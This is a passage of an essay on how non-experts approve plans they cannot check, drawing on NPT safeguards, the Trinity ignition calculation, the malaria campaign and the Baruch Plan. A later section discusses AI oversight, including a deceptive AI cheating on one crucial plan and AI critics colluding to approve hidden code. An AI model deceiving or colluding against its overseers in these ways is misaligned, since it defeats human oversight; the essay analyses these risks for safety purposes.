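The problem is worse at larger plants. If a plant handled eight times as much plutonium with the same percentage error, inspectors could not reliably detect a loss below about 132 kg, more than 16 significant quantities. Tightening the limit on false alarms to 1% also makes losses harder to detect, raising the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect at the original plant to about 20 kg. With a 5% limit, inspectors who draw up one balance a year at each of 20 plants where no plutonium has been diverted should expect one false alarm a year.

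This is why the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and more frequent checks. The agency describes accounting as fundamentally important, and containment and surveillance as a complement to it. A diplomat who has never seen a fuel plant can understand the trade-off between missed losses and false alarms and form a view on where to set the threshold, but would need a specialist to judge whether the error really is 5 kg.

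### What Iraq changed

The balance covers only material that inspectors know about. When governments drew up the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, West Germany, Japan and others feared that intrusive inspections would burden their industries and expose commercial secrets. The agreement applied to all nuclear material in peaceful use, but inspectors mainly checked what each country declared.

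Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969 and had IAEA inspectors at its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons. One of its methods was the electromagnetic separation that Groves had used in the 1940s.

The agency had been checking whether a country's declaration was correct, and now it also had to check whether it was complete. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2 to work out how, and divided the measures into those it could take under existing agreements and those that required new powers. The first kind included taking environmental samples at sites it already inspected, since tiny traces can reveal what a plant has been doing. The second kind led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a country reports more of its nuclear activities and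 gives inspectors access to more places.

Since the early 2000s the IAEA has also drawn up separate approaches for individual countries. The agency works out the steps a country could take to acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, whatever the country's intentions, and aims its inspections at those steps.

If a country has both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. Inspectors reach this conclusion when they have found no indication of hidden material or plants. Judging that nothing is hidden can never be as firm as counting what is present, but it directly addresses the failure in Iraq.

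The regime still has two large limits. The additional protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 countries have brought it into force, Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Inspections are also much narrower in countries that have nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions covered only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, and only the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan.

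### Has the treaty stopped the spread?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time and there are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The comparison makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and was describing a possibility to avoid more than making a forecast. Still, the spread of nuclear weapons did slow. Five countries tested a weapon in the 19 years from 1945 to 1964. Israel is generally thought to have had its first by about 1967. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them. South Africa built six, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

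Supporters make a stronger claim about members. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The claim is accurate, but it depends on the word "while", because North Korea made plutonium as a member and tested its first bomb after it left. The article also reports two main reasons that supporters give for the treaty's effect. The first is that it makes members less uncertain about what others are doing.

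A good record among members may also mean only that the treaty attracts countries with no interest in the bomb. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries don't want nuclear weapons and 20 do, and that half of those 20 will try to build them whether or not they sign the treaty. If the 80 join and the 20 stay out, ten outsiders will try and no member will, so the treaty will look perfectly effective even though it changed no country's behavior.

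In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared NPT members with non-members and tried to adjust for how inclined each country was to join, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

Other researchers have found less evidence that the treaty works. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The article also discusses whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all. That is hard to do because almost every country has joined, which leaves few outsiders for comparison, and on most counts fewer than about 20 countries have ever seriously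 tried to build a bomb. Countries can also join because they have already given up seeking nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, for example, wound down their nuclear rivalry before they joined in the 1990s.

Alliances are probably the strongest rival explanation. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built weapons, but they had American protection and much to lose by angering the United States. American pressure helped to stop South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s, partly by getting the country to ratify the NPT, so the two explanations partly overlap.

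Cost explains less than it seems to about why so few countries have nuclear weapons, since Pakistan and North Korea are both poor and both built them. Lack of interest explains a great deal. Most countries have no enemy threatening enough to justify building a bomb, and research that CSIS cites links demand for nuclear weapons to military disputes and lasting rivalries. Sweden had the skill to build a bomb and did much of the work, then dropped the idea in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much the coming Non-Proliferation Treaty influenced that decision.

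The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, mainly by giving undecided governments more to lose if they built nuclear weapons. It is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25 and nine.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. Within months, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. This was an early success for the methods introduced after Iraq, but later efforts to stop the program were much less successful. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, suspended it, and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States. That agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006 and has tested five more since. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated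 in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

Iran is still a member, and its case has gone through almost every stage of the regime. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, and the Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement with six world powers suspended the sanctions and limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond that limit.

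*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian text of a report by IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, recounts what happened next. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA halted its work in Iran and withdrew its inspectors for safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

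Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran denies seeking a bomb and has not said what happened to the uranium.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr. By then the agency had gone 17 months without seeing material that it would normally want to check every month. In its November report, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, which doesn't mean that Iran did so.

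The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council a second time. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the referral and either can veto a resolution.

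Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but it has reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). At the end of November, its nuclear chief added that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

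Some Iranian politicians want Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers argue that accepting the heaviest supervision brought Iran no security and helped its enemies choose their targets. A proposal to leave reached parliament's agenda in October, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, although the foreign ministry said Iran would keep its obligations as long as it remained a member.

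The lawmakers' complaint about targets could do lasting damage, even though it comes from a government's own supporters and Iran's critics would reply that the country's undeclared nuclear work brought on the crisis. Countries accept inspection partly because they expect openness to make them safer. If they come to believe that it makes them easier to bomb, the reasoning behind Article III no longer holds.

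In both countries the inspectors noticed a problem well before anyone resolved it. Other governments then had to decide what to do, and the treaty gives them no procedure for that. They have tried sanctions, negotiated limits and air strikes. The strikes on Iran wrecked its three known enrichment plants, but they also left the inspectors unable to tell where the uranium was.

### The 2026 Review Conference

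The treaty's members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review it, and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupies.

This time the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the text for adoption.

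The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, even though its draft outcome document had been cut from 13 pages to eight. A paragraph on the weapons of North Korea, the only country that has left the treaty to build a bomb, was removed, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about most things but cooperated to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Earlier drafts had criticised the expansion of arsenals and stressed the urgency of disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on the nuclear-weapon states' resistance to these commitments and on the Iran war.

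The importance of this failure is debatable. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and the American delegate wondered whether the review process had lost its relevance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the legal obligations of all 191 members remain in force. The treaty survived the failures of 2015 and 2022, and inspections do not depend on a final document. But the project's overseers use review conferences to compare the plan with its results, and they have not managed to do so jointly since 2010. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) thinks that countries still voice strong support for the treaty but follow through weakly. The next conference is in 2031.

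### Is this one plan?

NPT members have never amended the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments have therefore changed the regime through additions outside the treaty, and no single body approved them all.

| Year | Addition | Who approved it |
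|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Model agreement for safeguards | The IAEA's board |
| 1978 | Common rules for nuclear exports | 15 supplier governments |
| 1992 | Controls on dual-use exports | The Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| 1995 | Indefinite extension of the treaty | The treaty's members |
| 1997 | Additional protocol | The IAEA's board, then each country that signs |
| 2004 | Duty to keep weapons from terrorists and other private groups | The UN Security Council |

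A minister could have understood any one of these. The regime's overall aim is less clear than it was for smallpox or the ozone layer, because governments joined for different reasons. The nuclear powers wanted to stop the spread of weapons, while many other members thought they had also agreed on a route to abolishing them. The NPT's text supports both readings, and the dispute over Article VI has lasted more than 50 years. Arsenals are far smaller than at their peak in the 1980s, but the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow did more to shrink them than the NPT did.

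It is easy to see how inspections help before anyone is caught cheating. A country that knows it would be caught in time has less reason to cheat, and its neighbours have less reason to fear that it will. Once inspectors report a suspected violation, enforcement depends on the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. The negotiators knew this in 1968 but had nothing better to offer.

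This project has the most developed system of the four for delegating the job of checking the details. The IAEA has its own inspectors and laboratories, so nobody has to take a country's word for how much plutonium it holds. But governments limited what the agency could look for, and they realized how much that mattered only after seeing what Iraq had done. Experts can miss something important when their overseers ask them too narrow a question.

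The negotiators foresaw some consequences better than others. They overestimated the usefulness of peaceful nuclear explosions, but they worried correctly that civilian reactors would produce a great deal of plutonium. They also wrote a withdrawal clause with no rule about what a departing country could keep.

The nonproliferation regime is the most relevant of the four cases to the argument about AI because it is meant to restrict a dangerous technology among rivals who want its benefits, and some people have proposed an IAEA for AI. Of the four, it also most plainly failed to end the danger it addressed. Four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far survived each addition. The regime's most important reforms came after failures, so it gives little reassurance about AI if Yudkowsky is right that there is only one try.

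The governments of 1968 approved a bargain and a way of checking it, but they do not deserve credit for the whole regime. Their successors repaired it piece by piece, usually after a shock, with decisions in 1978, 1992 and 1997. Most of the repairs were easy to understand, and some worked. None established what should happen when a member keeps inspectors away from ten significant quantities of uranium for a year and a half.

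## How did overseers approve what they could not check themselves?

The overseers of all four projects had to accept technical claims they could not check. The diplomats who negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty left it to inspectors to work out whether plutonium was missing. Roosevelt could not have checked a reactor calculation, and few health ministers could have checked an estimate of how fast smallpox spreads. The overseers relied instead on independent reviewers, money released in stages, small trials, and results that anyone could see.

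Groves had the Lewis committee to review his plants, and the members of the Montreal Protocol had their panels of engineers. The closest thing to a review of the bomb's theory was a conference that Oppenheimer held at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Robert Serber, one of Oppenheimer's theorists, writes in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that it was partly meant as an independent assessment of whether a bomb was a reasonable possibility. The visitors were certainly as able as the people whose work they were judging, but they were not fully independent. Serber thinks they had probably read the same British papers that he had started from.

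Releasing money in stages lets a layman judge a project by whether it has delivered what he last paid for. Roosevelt paid for an investigation before he paid for factories. This safeguard weakens when people are in a hurry. The Manhattan Project decided to build its plutonium reactors before anyone had measured how many neutrons plutonium releases when it splits, though a bomb would not work with too few. Los Alamos made the measurement in July 1943, using a barely visible speck of plutonium, and found that it released enough.

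Small trials worked well for smallpox, because the campaign could try containment in one region before recommending it everywhere. The bomb's designers could experiment much less. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) explains that a full test would use up at least one bomb's worth of material, so the laboratory could run one or two at most. It tested the parts separately and relied on theory to predict how they would behave together.

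Results that anyone can see are the best of these substitutes, because judging them takes no expertise. A delegate could count smallpox cases, and nobody at the Trinity test in July 1945 needed a physicist to tell them that the bomb had worked. But results arrive after the approval, so they help only when overseers can still change course after a failure. The physicists at Berkeley faced a question where the first failure would have left no chance to do that.

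### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The conference spent much of its time on a weapon nobody had asked for, in which an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, the weapon's main enthusiast, then asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread around the world.

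In a 1991 interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the numbers and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back. Serber remembers the question lasting only a few hours. He says Oppenheimer told Compton by telephone, which Serber considers a big mistake because Compton didn't keep quiet about it.

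The calculation compares how fast fusion adds energy to hot air with how fast radiation removes it. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, which takes an enormous temperature. Electrons in the hot air give off radiation, and because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes without heating the air nearby. The fire spreads only if fusion in each newly heated region supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

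Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists used the highest reaction rate that theory allowed and assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one. Hawkins and colleagues record that even at three million electron volts, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the estimated temperature at which deuterium would start to burn, which was itself hotter than a fission bomb.

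Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed the most detailed public account of the argument, a report known as LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, so it is unclear whether LA-602 gives exactly the reasoning that the physicists relied on before the test.

LA-602 gives the same answer, with some reservations. Radiation always removed more energy than fusion supplied, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and the three physicists called this disquieting. Only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on a side, could reach the temperatures that worried them. Even then, the hot electrons would lose so much energy to light by Compton scattering that the reaction would die out. (The effect is named after the same Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer had alarmed.)

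Their final paragraph is more cautious than their summary. They left open a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. They also wanted further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such an explosion. Igniting the oceans would take twenty times the deuterium they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

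### Who could follow the calculation, and who heard of it?

About ten people attended the conference. Anyone else who wanted to check the answer needed both a security clearance and a good knowledge of nuclear theory. Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1946, wrote to Bethe that year because he feared that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He worked on high pressures and admitted that he was ignorant of nuclear physics. Stimson, who was not a physicist, was even less able to check the answer himself.

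Compton could have followed the calculation, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw it or Konopinski's better one. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported that he had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster slightly below one in three million. Other versions of the story say three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of disaster at all. The origin of both figures is unclear, since LA-602 and the official history compare energy gained with energy lost and do not calculate a probability.

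It is much less clear what the politicians heard. Serber says the question got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent it back to the scientists. He doesn't identify the document or its readers. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, told The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the dangers to life on Earth. None of these accounts describes Roosevelt, Stimson or Truman considering the question, although that doesn't prove nobody mentioned it to them.

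In the film *Oppenheimer* (2023), Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances of the bomb test destroying the world are near zero. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that a version of this conversation took place, but its scientist then describes an exchange between Teller and Bethe.

Hitler may have heard more about his own scientists' doubts. Ord quotes the later recollection of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of the Earth turning into a glowing star. The Germans' worry was about fission, while the Americans' was about igniting the atmosphere, and Speer had reasons to tell a good story after the war. If Speer's account is right, Hitler knew that his scientists had not resolved their question, whereas the American scientists considered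 theirs resolved and may never have told their leaders about it.

Conant had helped run the whole Manhattan Project and knew that physicists had dismissed the idea that the bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. People at Trinity were joking about it a few minutes before the explosion. But the flash lasted longer than he expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere really had caught fire.

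Ord gives the physicists credit for taking Teller's question seriously, but thinks they answered it in poor conditions, because secrecy ruled out outside review and they wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests the project could have asked one group to make the best case against the test and another to work through the problem separately.

He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The American scientists had more time and experience than the group at Berkeley, but the explosion was about three times as large as the five megatons they expected. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing.

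The chance that a risk calculation is wrong can matter more than the risk it gives. Suppose physicists put the risk of disaster at one in three million, but there is a 1% chance that their argument contains a serious error, in which case the real risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then adds a risk of one in 100,000, thirty times the figure they reported. An overseer who can't follow the physics can still ask how often calculations like this one turn out to be wrong.

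### How can a layperson choose between experts?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that someone can use to judge experts without understanding their subject.

| Evidence | In the case of the burning atmosphere |
|---|---|
| How well each expert argues and answers the other | Teller gave up his own suggestion after Bethe's calculation |
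| Whether other experts agree | The other physicists at Berkeley accepted the answer |
| What qualified people think of the experts, including their credentials | Bethe had worked out nuclear reactions that power the stars |
| The experts' interests and biases | They wanted a bomb, but they would have died in the fire |
| The experts' track records | Good on the theory of the bomb, but nobody had a record on this kind of question |

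The case best illustrates argument between experts. Goldman thinks a layperson can often notice when only one side has an answer to every objection, although a glib speaker can exploit this. Teller's retreat was better evidence than a glib answer would have been, because he had raised the idea himself and badly wanted fusion to be easy. But Stimson was not in Berkeley to see it, so he would have had to take somebody's word for it.

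The Berkeley physicists' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Goldman warns that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would have agreed whatever the truth was, as a guru's disciples would. The physicists were not disciples, but they belonged to one small group, and one of them, Teller, later put Konopinski on the problem.

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can watch to see whether a predicted eclipse occurs. The physicists had some successful predictions too. In 1943 Serber gave early estimates of the material each bomb needed, 15 kg of uranium-235 or 5 kg of plutonium, and Hawkins and colleagues judge both roughly right, partly through luck. But track records can't test experts who rule out the end of the world, because nobody would survive to record a mistake, so all of these experts have perfect records.

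### What if the planner is better than every reviewer?

Serber describes how Teller came in each morning with a bright idea and Bethe demolished it overnight. This check worked because Bethe was as good a physicist as Teller and had no attachment to Teller's ideas. In general, delegated checks depend on reviewers who can keep up with the planner and don't share the planner's aims. If the planner is an AI more able than any person, no human reviewer can do what Bethe did. Another AI might have the ability, but its overseers would need a reason to believe it was on their side.

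Most of Goldman's evidence is also less reliable when the expert is an AI. A very able AI could win any argument in front of a layperson, whether or not it was right. A deceptive AI could build up an excellent record over years, then cheat on the one plan that mattered. Bethe and Teller needed a breathable atmosphere as much as everyone else did, but an AI might not.

In his open agency model, Drexler would rely on diverse, independent AI critics, which can be as capable as the planner. He argues that this can make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic.

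In item 28 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human overseers cannot mentally check all the options that a smarter system searches. In item 29, he adds that nobody can tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its effects will be good, because those effects depend on a huge and poorly understood world. Able and honest critics would largely answer item 28, because they could search options that people can't. They would help less with item 29, since they might lack the same facts about the world.

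Item 35 concerns the AIs that check other AIs' work. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to cooperate by reasoning about one another's code, even if they want different things. In his example, one AI designs a machine and hides inside it the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the AI that checks the design. The checker sees the hidden code and approves the design. The people overseeing them see two AIs with different goals agree, as they had asked.

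A group of critics is much more likely to catch a flaw if their mistakes are independent. Suppose five critics each miss a particular flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if they all fail together in 5% of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same data or share a reason to keep quiet, the flaw gets through at least 5% of the time, even with a hundred more critics like them.

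Overseers could look for shared blind spots by planting flaws in plans and seeing which ones every critic misses. Collusion would be much harder to detect this way, because colluding critics could report the planted flaws but not the real ones. Yudkowsky's bargain, however, requires AIs that can verify each other's commitments, and he excludes human-level systems from it. Drexler's proposal therefore looks fairly strong for AIs somewhat better than their reviewers. It is weakest for the systems that worry Yudkowsky most, because nobody yet knows how to establish that two of them are independent.

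### Why can't a program check the plan?

Mathematicians can already accept work from an author they don't trust if a computer can check it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean's core is a fairly small program that tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules, and the test is the same whether the proof comes from a student, a professor or an AI that is trying to cheat.

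The proof checker only needs to be able to apply the rules, and it has no aims that could align with the author's. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless, and check that the author hasn't slipped in an extra assumption. The theorem, definitions and assumptions are much shorter than the proof, which may run to thousands of lines that nobody reads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors.

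A machine-checked proof gives people confidence that the details are correct even if they cannot follow the argument. Overseers of an AI plan would like the same confidence. They could then read the plan's aim, let a program check the rest, and stop caring who wrote the plan.

Plans for acting on the world can't be checked this way, because they rest on claims that logic alone can't settle. A program that checked every line of algebra in LA-602 would still not have established how often nitrogen nuclei react, which nobody had measured, or whether air could burn in some way Konopinski hadn't imagined. Castle Bravo's designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7 was inert, and checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. The threshold for smallpox vaccination has a short, valid proof, but the threshold doesn't hold in a country where people don't mix evenly.

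The aim is also hard to write down. A mathematician can state exactly what a proof has to show, but nobody has a formal definition of a good outcome for the world that a program could check a plan against.

Parts of a plan can still be proved correct. Engineers can prove that a piece of software meets its specification, and an AI that wrote the software could be required to supply the proof. If an AI did this wherever it could, its overseers would only have to check its assumptions about the world, and they could ask for an experiment to test each one. When physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the list of assumptions would have included the nitrogen reaction rate, but it would have covered other kinds of burning only if somebody had thought of them.

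## What do failed plans and missing cases do to the argument?

Overseers who cannot check a plan's assumptions can still ask how often similar plans have worked. They cannot learn this from the four projects, because people cite those projects for having worked, at least in part. Statisticians call it selection on the outcome when someone picks cases by their result and then treats them as evidence of how likely that result was.

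Suppose governments have approved five world-changing plans that they could understand, and four succeeded. The success rate is 80%. Now suppose they approved 100, and everyone has forgotten the 96 that failed. The rate is 4%, but anyone who knows only about the four successes sees the same evidence in both cases. The difference matters to overseers who will accept only AI plans they can understand. If they have five such plans to try, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is above 99.9% at an 80% success rate and about 18% at a 4% rate.

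A single success is enough to show that overseers can understand the plan for a world-changing project, so failed plans and missing cases don't undermine that claim. But the way the cases were selected weakens the inference from four successes to an understandable plan for ending the acute risk period. The list also can't show whether the overseers' understanding helped, because it includes no plans that overseers didn't understand.

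A fairer list would start with all the projects that were approved, whether or not they succeeded. The World Health Assembly has voted to eradicate malaria (1955), smallpox (1959), polio (1988) and guinea-worm disease (1991). Only smallpox has been eradicated, though polio and guinea worm have become rare.

Treaties offer a larger sample. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and pooled the 82 better ones. They found consistent success only for treaties on trade and finance, and they doubt the value of other treaties that lack enforcement mechanisms. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, but it restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so its success fits their finding quite well.

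### The malaria programme

In May 1955, four years before the smallpox vote, the Assembly approved a global campaign against malaria by an overwhelming majority. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from person to person, and many rest on indoor walls after feeding. DDT sprayed on those walls kept killing mosquitoes for six months to a year, while teams had to spray pyrethrum, an older insecticide, every week.

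The epidemiologist George Macdonald used a mathematical model to show why killing adult mosquitoes should work so well. The parasite needs roughly ten days to mature inside a mosquito before the insect can pass it on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live for ten days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70%, only about 3% live that long, and those have fewer days left to bite. The two effects reduce transmission about fortyfold, whereas halving the number of mosquitoes would only halve it. After a few years of spraying, people's existing infections would die out, and the spraying could stop.

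Delegates could follow this plan at least as easily as the later smallpox plan. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece in 1951, and supporters wanted to finish before the insecticide stopped working. Critics doubted that teams could carry out the plan in vast areas with poor roads and no public health service. They also warned that people would lose their immunity, which would put them in danger if the spraying had to stop. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that nobody knew how to deal with tropical Africa, and that this was one of the main objections in the 1955 debate.

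A WHO expert committee designed the malaria campaign in 1956. Its members assumed they had all the knowledge they needed, so they considered further research unnecessary and wanted no local departures from the central plan. Countries could get international money only if they adopted the committee's methods as well as its goal. Programmes stopped draining marshes and at first treated antimalarial drugs as redundant. They also chose newly trained staff over experienced malaria specialists, who tended to adapt the strategy to local conditions. A UNICEF regional director told the agency's board that the schedule was now known exactly: four or five years of campaign, then three of consolidation.

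The campaign greatly reduced the area of the world with malaria, although Nájera and colleagues add that most of the gains came in places that already had good control programmes. *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries, mainly islands, fairly rich countries and a few poor ones with good health services. The campaign left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start.

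Elsewhere the plan failed, partly because some mosquitoes became resistant, others avoided the sprayed walls, and some fed outdoors, where the spray never reached them. According to *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication*, the planners had also underestimated how efficiently African mosquitoes spread the disease, and they had no safe drug for clearing the parasite from whole populations. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria fund, stopped paying in 1963.

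Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists, but its surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures, and a large epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the World Health Assembly conceded that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should try to control it instead.

The overseers of the malaria plan understood its aim and route, and they approved it despite having heard the objection that turned out to matter most. According to Nájera and colleagues, the smallpox planners took the malaria failure into account when designing their own programme. They stated principles and gave examples of methods instead of issuing directives as the malaria committee had, and they kept doing research. One of the four successes therefore depended partly on a failure that the usual list omits.

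### The Baruch Plan

The malaria programme won approval but failed in the field, while the American plan to put atomic energy under international control was never approved.

In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer wrote a detailed proposal for the State Department, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and other bomb materials and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its soil. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages.

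President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, and Baruch changed it. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. When he introduced the plan at the UN on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

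Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials thought they could keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

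The order of the stages was also a problem. Henry Wallace, by then the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Inspection was a related problem, because any system open enough to reassure Washington would have shown the American military where to bomb. Iranian lawmakers make the same complaint about inspections today.

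Diplomats on both sides could follow this plan, and Soviet officials understood it well enough to see why it would hurt them. Understanding a plan can therefore make it easier to refuse. The plan also contained a technical mistake. It called for the Authority to supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this is not possible, although people at the time believed it was.

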